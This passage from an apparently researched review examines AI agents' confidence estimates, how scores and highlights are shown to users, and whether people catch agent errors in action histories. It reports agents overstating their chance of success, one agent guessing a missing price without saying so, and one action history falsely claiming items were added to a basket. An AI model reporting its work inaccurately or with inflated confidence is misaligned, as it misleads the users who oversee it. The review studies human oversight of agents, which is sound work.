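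Part of the improvement came from lower estimates overall. With GPT, the bug search reduced estimates by about the same amount for successes (11 points) as for failures (12 points). With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, as they should if the search finds real bugs, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Kaddour and colleagues got a far lower ECE, 0.01, by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews, which means fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. Like the relabelling in the invented example, this leaves the ranking as poor as before.

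Claude's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, by which point it was too pessimistic. The estimate fell in 97% of Claude's runs, and by slightly more in those that went on to succeed, so a user watching it live would have learned very little from it.

Agreement between the models didn't indicate accuracy either. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

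The reviewing agents could read code but not run it, so an agent that tests its own work might judge that work more accurately. The three models also date from late 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from spring 2026, by asking each agent for its confidence after every task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. GAIA is a set of research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files.

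Some of the apparent overconfidence in such tests may come from errors in the tests. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 customer service tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Calibration looked worse when the faulty tasks were included, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Learning from the whole run

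Two methods from 2026 try to improve the estimates by learning from outcomes, one with a separate formula and the other by training the agent itself.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, present a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It summarises the token probabilities of a run in 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the run was. A simple formula weights each number and turns the total into a probability of success. Such a formula needs few examples, and with 100 to 400 runs to learn from, it did better than neural networks and its results varied less.

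Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of questions and tasks. The table gives the ECE and then the AUROC for three of them: factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). The middle row uses the token probabilities of the last step after temperature scaling, another way of adjusting scores to past results. The last row shows a version of the method that uses only the most useful of the 48 numbers.

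| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Last-step token probability, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On the first two sets, the formula's clearest gain over rescaled token probabilities is in discrimination, or how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On HLE, it almost eliminates the calibration error but hardly changes discrimination. The improvement there probably reflects mainly that the agent gets most of these questions wrong, which is useful to know but doesn't help a user decide which answers to keep.

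The method works less well on unfamiliar tasks. A formula trained on SimpleQA transferred well to other factual questions, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues then trained a general version on seven of the eight sets and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a formula trained on GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686). Most of the sets contain short-answer questions, so the results provide little evidence about agents that fill in forms or buy things.

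A separate test supports using the whole run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several confidence estimates for three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.70, and Holistic Trajectory Calibration had one of 0.58 to 0.80. The best results, from 0.70 to 0.84, came from formulas that used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Only someone who runs the model can read these, so AI companies and users of open models can use this method, but a developer who rents a closed model can't.

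### Training an agent to predict its own outcome

The other approach trains the agent to state its confidence accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at every step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the outcome was known, each statement received a reward of 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability. Earlier methods had mostly rewarded confidence that matched the correctness of a single answer or step.

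With recorded runs, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the text adventure TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Part of this gain is less useful than it looks because failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step alone suggests failure. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, outperforming the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara controlled for these two factors, the agent's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

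Hathidara also trained the agent while it was playing ALFWorld, where it succeeded in about 20% of attempts. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the success rate stayed about the same. As a control, training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format did not improve calibration. Hathidara points out that much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning how rarely attempts succeed. The first three steps of each attempt give better evidence of discrimination. Of the 10% of these steps where the agent was most confident, 56–66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training.

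The trained agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In the museum example, it might learn that orders with student discounts often go wrong, without noticing that the current order has gone wrong. Knowing which tasks are likely to fail helps a user decide whether to delegate them, while knowing that an attempt is going badly helps the user decide whether to stop it. In TextWorld, training did make the agent somewhat better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but only in the first few steps.

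### Showing a measured success rate instead

If agents have trouble judging their own work, an interface could show how often they have succeeded before. Rabanser and colleagues propose studying whether estimates based on measured reliability would match users' trust to an agent's abilities better than the agent's own statements do. For the museum order, the interface might show that the agent got 93 of its last 100 ticket orders right.

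The results of Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a model's overall success rate would be a more accurate measure of confidence than an estimate made for each task. Always stating each model's actual success rate would have given Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from estimates made before or after the work, or from combining the two, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The comparison somewhat favors the success rates, because they come from the same 100 tasks, whereas a real interface would have to use rates from earlier tasks.

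A single rate gives every order the same number, so the user cannot use it to decide which one to check. Separate rates for different kinds of order would help if the agent fails predictably. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent is on a task by running the task several times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in three of five attempts scores 0.04. They found that consistency was still low across the models, so past results are a limited guide to the next attempt. Somebody also has to check enough orders to measure the rates, which go out of date when the company changes the model or the museum redesigns its website.

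Nobody has yet reported the comparison with users that Rabanser and colleagues call for. A more accurate confidence estimate may have little effect if people don't notice it or don't know how to use it.

### What a "90% confident" badge can mean

A "90% confident" badge on the finished ticket order could mean that the model assigned high probability to the words it generated, that it wrote "90" when asked how confident it was, or that nine of ten trial runs picked the same slot. None of these implies that nine in ten such orders are right. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini gave estimates near 100% but had a success rate of only about 20%.

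The badge can show a real success rate if the company has checked past orders with the same score and found that about 90% were correct. Those orders have to be similar to the current one and come from the same version of the agent. The company also has to say whether the figure covers the choice of slot or the whole purchase, and what it counted as a success. If it counted every order that reached a confirmation page, an order for the wrong day would count as a success.

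Even when a 90% confidence estimate is accurate, about one order in ten will be wrong, and the estimate does not show which. It also does not show how much harm an error would do or whether the user could undo it. A user might reasonably accept 90% for a draft they will read anyway, but still check a non-refundable ticket marked with the same 90% badge.

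## How confidence is displayed, and what users do with it

A badge that marks an order as "90% confident" can prevent a mistake only if it changes what the user does, such as by making them recheck the date. Researchers have tried many such displays, mostly with an AI's answers to questions and rarely with its actions. The displays often changed how much people agreed with the AI or how much they checked, but rarely made their final decisions clearly more accurate.

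### Numbers, colours, diagrams and words

The table shows seven ways to express confidence in the museum order.

| Form | What the user sees | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "85% confident" | What the number measures |
| Frequency | "Right 17 times out of 20 on orders like this" | Which orders count as similar |
| Bar | A grey bar, 15% of it red | The same as for a percentage |
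| Label | "High confidence" | Where "high" begins |
| Colour on words | "Sunday" on a dark red background | Whether the word is wrong or just one of several that would fit |
| Node diagram | "This order fits your request", linked to arguments for and against, each with a score | How the scores combine |
| Wording | "I'm not sure, but this looks like the student price" | How unsure the agent is |

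A score for the whole order takes a second to read but does not show where an error might be. Colours and diagrams can show this, but they take longer to read.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed several designs to eight chatbot users and found that the users disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already "double-checked", so she "wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. A user who thinks 85% means the answer has already been checked has less reason to check it than one who thinks it means a 15% chance of error.

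Most of the eight preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But in a later experiment with 5,151 American adults, percentages received the lowest trust ratings of any design. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or nothing.

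The displays had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected trust. This is unsurprising, because a confidence score adds little for someone who already knows whether the answer is right. An agent's user often doesn't know, and may act on the first impression. Participants didn't have to use or check the answers, so the experiment did not test what people would do with them.

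### Why a good score may not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right in similar cases, a figure that matched its real performance well. All participants earned five cents for each correct final decision and lost two cents for each wrong one.

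Participants who saw no confidence score relied on the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw one relied on it more often when its confidence was above 80%. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing the score brought participants' trust in line with the AI's confidence but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

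A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Compared with following the AI every time, the number of correct decisions changes by

Change = Σ n_c × (h_c − a_c)

Here n_c is the number of cases at confidence level c in which the user relies on their own judgement. In those cases, the user is right at rate h_c, and the AI would have been right at rate a_c. A low score can lead the user to overrule the AI more often, which increases n_c. That helps only if the user is right more often than the AI in those cases, so the user needs to know something that the AI doesn't, or be able to find it out.

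In the hypothetical ticket example, the display marked 20 orders as doubtful, but 12 of them were right and only 8 were wrong. If a user replaced all 20 with guesses that were right half the time, about 10 orders would be correct instead of 12. But a user who remembered asking for Saturday could find all 8 errors by reading the date on each order.

The participants in the income experiment were closer to the user who guesses. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. When the AI was confident, they mostly agreed with it anyway, so they had little to gain from trusting it more.

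Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that their AI could not see a person's marital status, the most useful of the eight facts. This did not help them use the scores better. The AI without that fact was almost as accurate as the AI with all eight (83% against 84% in a separate test), so knowing a person's marital status may have given participants little advantage.

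### Scores that are too high or too low

The income experiment used accurate scores, whereas AI agents often greatly overestimate their chance of success. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the effect of inaccurate scores on 126 people identifying cities from photos. Participants chose one of three cities, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

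| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Confidence scores that were ten percentage points too high or too low reduced the benefit of the AI's help by about two-fifths. People followed wrong advice more often when the scores were too high and rejected correct advice more often when the scores were too low. Only 26% of people using the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and 29% of those using the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

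In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three-quarters of those with inaccurate confidence scores now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI adopted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and overall did no better than people without the extra information. They trusted its predictions less, although it was still right 70% of the time. A note that "this agent tends to overstate its confidence" might also make users reject good work.

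Correcting the score itself would be better, but people may not react to the correction. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people a series of rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance of repayment. Calibrating the forecasts cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's actions followed the calibrated forecasts no more closely than the original ones.

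One reason may be that the original forecasts were fairly accurate. An error of six to nine percentage points is hard to detect when 30 or 35 people per group answer on a five-point scale. Correcting errors as large as those of the programming agents in the previous section would change the displayed scores much more.

Nizri and colleagues also tested a correction for how people perceive probabilities. It comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks, in which a stated probability p feels like

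w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, a stated 80% feels like about 68%. The correction approximately reverses this distortion by displaying a true 80% as about 94%. In both experiments, this made people's actions follow the calibrated forecasts significantly more closely, but their trust ratings hardly changed.

A forecast that shows 94% but comes true 80% of the time is no longer calibrated, and a user who tracks the results will find it overconfident. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the forecasts, which is different from measuring whether their choices improved.

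### One score, a diagram or coloured words

A long answer can be right in one place and wrong in another, so showing confidence in more detail seems useful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this on 192 Americans, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI's written answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in the AI's answers or search the web before deciding.

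There were 48 people in each of four groups. One saw the answer alone, and the others saw one of these displays:

- **A bar** covered the whole answer. The model stated a percentage, and the length of the red part showed its uncertainty.
- **A node diagram** covered the steps of the argument. The model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, then stated its uncertainty about each. A formula adjusted these figures.
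- **Coloured words** showed token probabilities. The software subtracted each word's probability from 1 and gave less probable words a darker red background. Users could hover over a word to see its exact value, or set a threshold to hide the weaker marks.

| | No display | Bar | Node diagram | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
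| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The coloured words significantly raised users' overall agreement with the AI, by nearly six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the gain and loss in accuracy cancelled out.

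Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the colours reassured people about particular parts of the text. People may have assumed that words without colour were safe. Token probabilities do not justify that assumption, because a model can give a wrong word a probability close to 1.

The node diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. Participants who saw it opened links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. One said there was no need to verify because the tool "summarized all key information". Some people seem to have treated studying the diagram as checking, although everything in it came from the same model as the answer.

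Participants checked less, but this did not significantly reduce their accuracy, perhaps because checking helped little with such hard questions. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right. A display that discourages checking could do more harm when users can verify the result with one click, as with a museum's confirmation page.

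The bar and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers. This could have been useful if it had led them to check more, but it didn't.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers prepared the answers in advance, so participants could not ask follow-up questions. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers did not correct its scores for overconfidence. Each display used a different method of estimating confidence, so differences between displays could come from the level of detail, the method or the visual design. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method. The increase in agreement was only just statistically significant, and the study tested many outcomes.

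### Highlighting what is likely to be wrong

Coloured words may work better if the colour marks probable errors instead of improbable wording. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Each programmer had up to ten minutes per piece to repair three faulty pieces of AI-written code. One piece had no highlights, one highlighted tokens the model had given a low probability, and one highlighted tokens a programmer would probably edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the code in advance and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed.

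| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits than when they marked low-probability code. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance in a study of this size.

One task shows why the methods differ. The code was supposed to write a number in base 7, but it added an extra zero to every result. The only likely edit was to that zero, while the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return". A function can have many acceptable names, so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean an error. There were so many of these highlights that one programmer said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

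The effect of highlighting depended on which tokens were highlighted. The programmers kept 35.3% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with 53.5% of the same tokens when they had no highlight. Highlighting low-probability tokens made almost no difference (73.9% kept with the highlight, 76.8% without).

The likely edits were close to the correct answers because other people had already repaired the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Even these highlights were incomplete. Deleting the extra zero was enough to pass the tests but left a rarer bug, which was missed by three of the nine programmers with this display and two of the eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether people stop looking for bugs once they have dealt with the highlight.

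Readers tend to like coloured text whether or not it improves their judgement. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of showing factuality scores, which estimate how likely each part of an answer is to be true, in two experiments with 208 people. Participants preferred an answer with every phrase coloured by its score, and they trusted it more than plain text and found it easier to check. Participants in an earlier comparison of six designs, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), preferred the same design. Reference numbers and highlights linked to sources raised their trust in the model but did not make accuracy easier to judge.

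These studies measured people's opinions, so they do not show that readers caught more false statements. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

Another option is to remove doubtful text. *Hide or Highlight*, by Do and Geyer, compared hiding such text with highlighting it, and Warren and colleagues note that removing false information can raise trust. But readers can't check a sentence they never see, so if the confidence score is wrong, a true statement may disappear unnoticed.

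*HoT* (2025) warns that highlights may also lead people to accept wrong answers. In its method, the model highlights facts from the question and the places where its answer uses them. The paper tests a possible remedy in which a second model rates its confidence in each highlight. Across 120 right and 120 wrong answers, the second model gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. However, it still gave a high rating to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers, so a display based on these ratings would make most of a wrong answer look sound.

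### Turning scores into a list of things to check

If an answer contains dozens of claims, the reader also has to decide which to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, which may be single words, sentences or pairs of inconsistent statements. For each one, the tool explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example by searching the web or asking another model.

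Eighteen regular users of AI chatbots, aged 18 to 26, tried U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same formula to estimate how likely a statement was to be true. Participants had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could make only five checks.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
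| Checks spent on statements without an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The tool saved time and almost eliminated wasted checks, but the difference in correct judgements was not significant. Participants still had to find and interpret evidence. The tool combined a ranking, finer marks, explanations and advice, so it is unclear which of these helped.

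The results do not show how many errors remained in the parts that U-Lens left unmarked. One participant said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully." Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time checking whether the tool had missed something. The texts came from a small model and contained enough errors to fill a list. With a better model, more of the listed items might be false alarms, and the few real errors might be harder to rank.

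### Saying "I'm not sure"

An AI can also express doubt in the wording of its answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the AI when it was wrong. The impersonal "There is uncertainty, but..." was less effective, even though it contains the same information.

Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that such phrases motivate people to verify what an AI tells them. In an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, they found that verification had positive effects on the user's experience. People who verified an answer by reading the AI's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked the sources, but found the process more seamless. Users' expertise also helped them verify efficiently and avoid overreliance.

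Users who checked sources may have been right to trust the answers more, if the sources confirmed them. The trust ratings alone can't show whether they were right, because they don't measure how often each group accepted a wrong answer.

Unlike a red background, a sentence such as "I'm not sure" can be read aloud by a screen reader or voice assistant. But it is no more reliable than a stated percentage unless developers check how often answers with that wording are wrong.

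### Drivers and an automated car's uncertainty

Experiments with automated cars are closer to supervising an agent, because the machine acts while the person attends to something else. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues put drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Some of them saw seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster than the others when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

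In another simulator experiment published that year, Johanna Beller and colleagues showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before they would have hit something than drivers without the symbol. They also understood better that the system could fail, but they trusted it more.

One display raised drivers' trust and the other lowered it, but both helped drivers take over. A display may lower trust by showing them the car's limits, or raise it by warning them in time.

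In a later simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, drivers adjusted their behaviour to several levels of displayed uncertainty and became more aware of the situation. In follow-up research that displayed the uncertainty of separate driving functions, less experienced drivers benefited most. In interviews, drivers named the extra mental work as a major obstacle. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback* that drivers have to glance regularly at the instrument panel to notice a change, which is difficult when they are absorbed in another task.

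Drivers could probably make better use of a confidence display than people answering medical questions, because the drivers had their own source of information. When the bars dropped, they could look at the road, and they already knew how to steer, so the display only had to show them when to look.

### From answers to actions

None of the question-answering experiments involved an agent that acts on a computer for the user. Some of their findings probably still apply, because people read a score in much the same way in both cases. Users of agents are likely to disagree about what "85% confident" means, fail to notice when a score is too high, and look less closely at anything unmarked.

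A score could help more with some agent tasks than it did with medical questions. The person who ordered the museum tickets knows which day they wanted, so if the date is marked as uncertain, they can check it even if the agent misread or lost that detail. This advantage disappears when people delegate a task because they can't do it themselves. Someone who asks an agent to repair a database may see "60% confident" and know no more than the agent about what is wrong.

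The timing of a confidence score matters more for actions than for answers. In the experiments, the score appeared next to an answer that people were already reading, and nothing happened until they decided. An agent may take forty actions while the user is in another room. A low score beside the twelfth action is useless if the user first sees it after the agent has sent the email. Drivers who look away face a similar problem, but a car on a motorway can't stop and wait, whereas most computer-use agents can. It makes more sense for a low score to trigger a pause before a step that the user can't undo than to appear only as a number on the screen.

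For steps the user can undo, the agent can wait until the end to show its confidence score, and use it to flag the parts of the result that need checking. The findings on U-Lens favour a short list with reasons, such as "The site showed two dates; check that you wanted Sunday", over a percentage next to every step.

The Sidekick experiment described earlier comes closest to testing these ideas, but its colours did not show a probability of success, and the coloured window came with several other features. To measure the effect of a confidence score alone, researchers would have to give people the same agent runs, with known errors, and vary only the score.

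## Action histories and displayed reasoning: whether users find errors in them

A confidence mark can show that the date on a ticket order needs checking, but the user then needs something to check it against. Many agents provide an action history and displayed reasoning for this purpose. Displayed reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Both records contain far more information than a confidence mark, but people who read them still miss many errors, and a better-organised record can make them more confident in a wrong result.

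### Small errors in a long history

The most detailed evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe three studies of Microsoft's agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent's ordinary history, which lists the plan, describes each action in text and adds a summary after each group of actions. A second panel shows the live browser and stores screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, so they could not watch any of them closely. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results below are what the person and the agent achieved together. The results cover only attempts that finished without technical problems.

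| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 1 of 9 |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetisers to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The aquarium task asked how much two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits a year. The calculation is simple:

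Saving = 4 × (day tickets for the family) − price of the annual passes

Suppose the two adults pay $40 each, the five-year-old pays $30, the two-year-old gets in free, and the passes cost $250 (these prices are invented). Over four visits, the family saves 4 × $110 − $250 = $190. If the agent can't find the child's price and guesses $20, its answer is $150. If Washington State residents get $5 off each paid ticket and the family lives there, the right answer is $130. If weekend tickets cost $4 more and the family goes only at weekends, the right answer is $238. All of these amounts are plausible, so a user can't tell from "$150" alone that the agent guessed a price.

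The real task had the same three complications. The agent's most common error, which it made six times, was to estimate the child's price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Three noticed that prices changed from day to day. One wanted the calculation based on the average price, one on the highest price and one on weekend prices only. Two noticed that the agent had assumed the family came from outside Washington, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

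Participants described the history as wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the history only if something seemed wrong, which does not catch errors in an answer that looks normal. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

Much of a typical history also doesn't help users check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 web agent runs by hand and marked the steps someone would need to see to verify the answer. On average, these made up 3 of the 12 steps in a run. The others were mostly page loading, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

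The one wrong pizza order had a different cause: the action history itself was wrong. It listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant read the history and believed it, and reading it more carefully would not have exposed the error.

### Three shorter versions

In the second study, 12 participants judged whether the results of finished runs were right. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, each with marked-up screenshots, and kept the full history available beside the summaries.

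- **The flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- **The citation summary** explained the answer in a short text, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- **The specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the museum tickets, a requirement might be "the visit is on Saturday" and an assumption "the museum accepts this student card".

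| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong results | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of right results | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 391 | 390 | 525 |

The ranking of the summaries rests on weak evidence. The figures in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. Participants could answer that they had too little information to decide, and the researchers counted this as correct for some tasks.

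Participants' comments give a better reason to list assumptions. One participant valued the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". In the aquarium task, a line such as "child's price estimated" would have pointed users to the most common error. But some people found it hard to relate the specification to what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full history eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

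### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full history. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished results, four with this display and four with the ordinary history. Half the results were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

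| | Ordinary history | Combined display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken to recognise a wrong result | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is an effect size, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual values vary:

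g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a correction for small samples. In the last row, the averages differ by 1.18 points, s is about 1.34 and J is about 0.96, which gives 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Each interval gives the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. For correct judgements, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study found no meaningful improvement but can't rule one out. The interval for speed includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. A larger study could easily find a much smaller effect.

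The combined display does not seem to have helped participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. Accuracy was higher with the combined display only because participants rejected two correct results when they used the ordinary history.

The change in confidence matters because people use their own doubts to decide what to recheck. With the ordinary history, participants' average confidence was 5.05 when they accepted a right result and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so feeling unsure was a useful warning. With the combined display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so rechecking only the results they felt unsure about would have done little to help them find the wrong ones.

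### Ticks based on the agent's own account

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks in the combined display may have contributed to this false confidence. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The researchers assigned these marks by hand but followed the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the history wrongly listed as met still got a green tick.

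Like the ticks in a coding agent's task list, such a tick is based only on the agent's own claim, but it looks as if the claim has been verified. The tick made the system seem "100% confident" to one participant.

The study can't show that the ticks caused the false confidence, because the checklist, links and highlights all changed together. Researchers could test this by showing people the same runs with and without ticks. They could also reserve the tick for requirements that separate software has checked on the website, and mark the others as "reported by the agent".

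### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the process seemed sound. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Some relied on the mere presence of evidence. One of them saw support "for all the criteria that I can think of".

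The process behind a result is a poor guide to whether the result is right when wrong runs look almost as sensible as right ones. Some wrong runs are easy to spot. If an agent looks for aquarium prices on a recipe website, its answer is probably wrong. But suppose half of an agent's results are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. A reasonable-looking process then raises the chance that the result is right from 50% to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. The aquarium errors were hard to spot for this reason, since the agent followed a sensible plan and guessed one number. Approving a plan in advance has the same weakness.

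People may not evaluate the process closely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one's content. If so, adding an explanation would raise trust whatever it contains.

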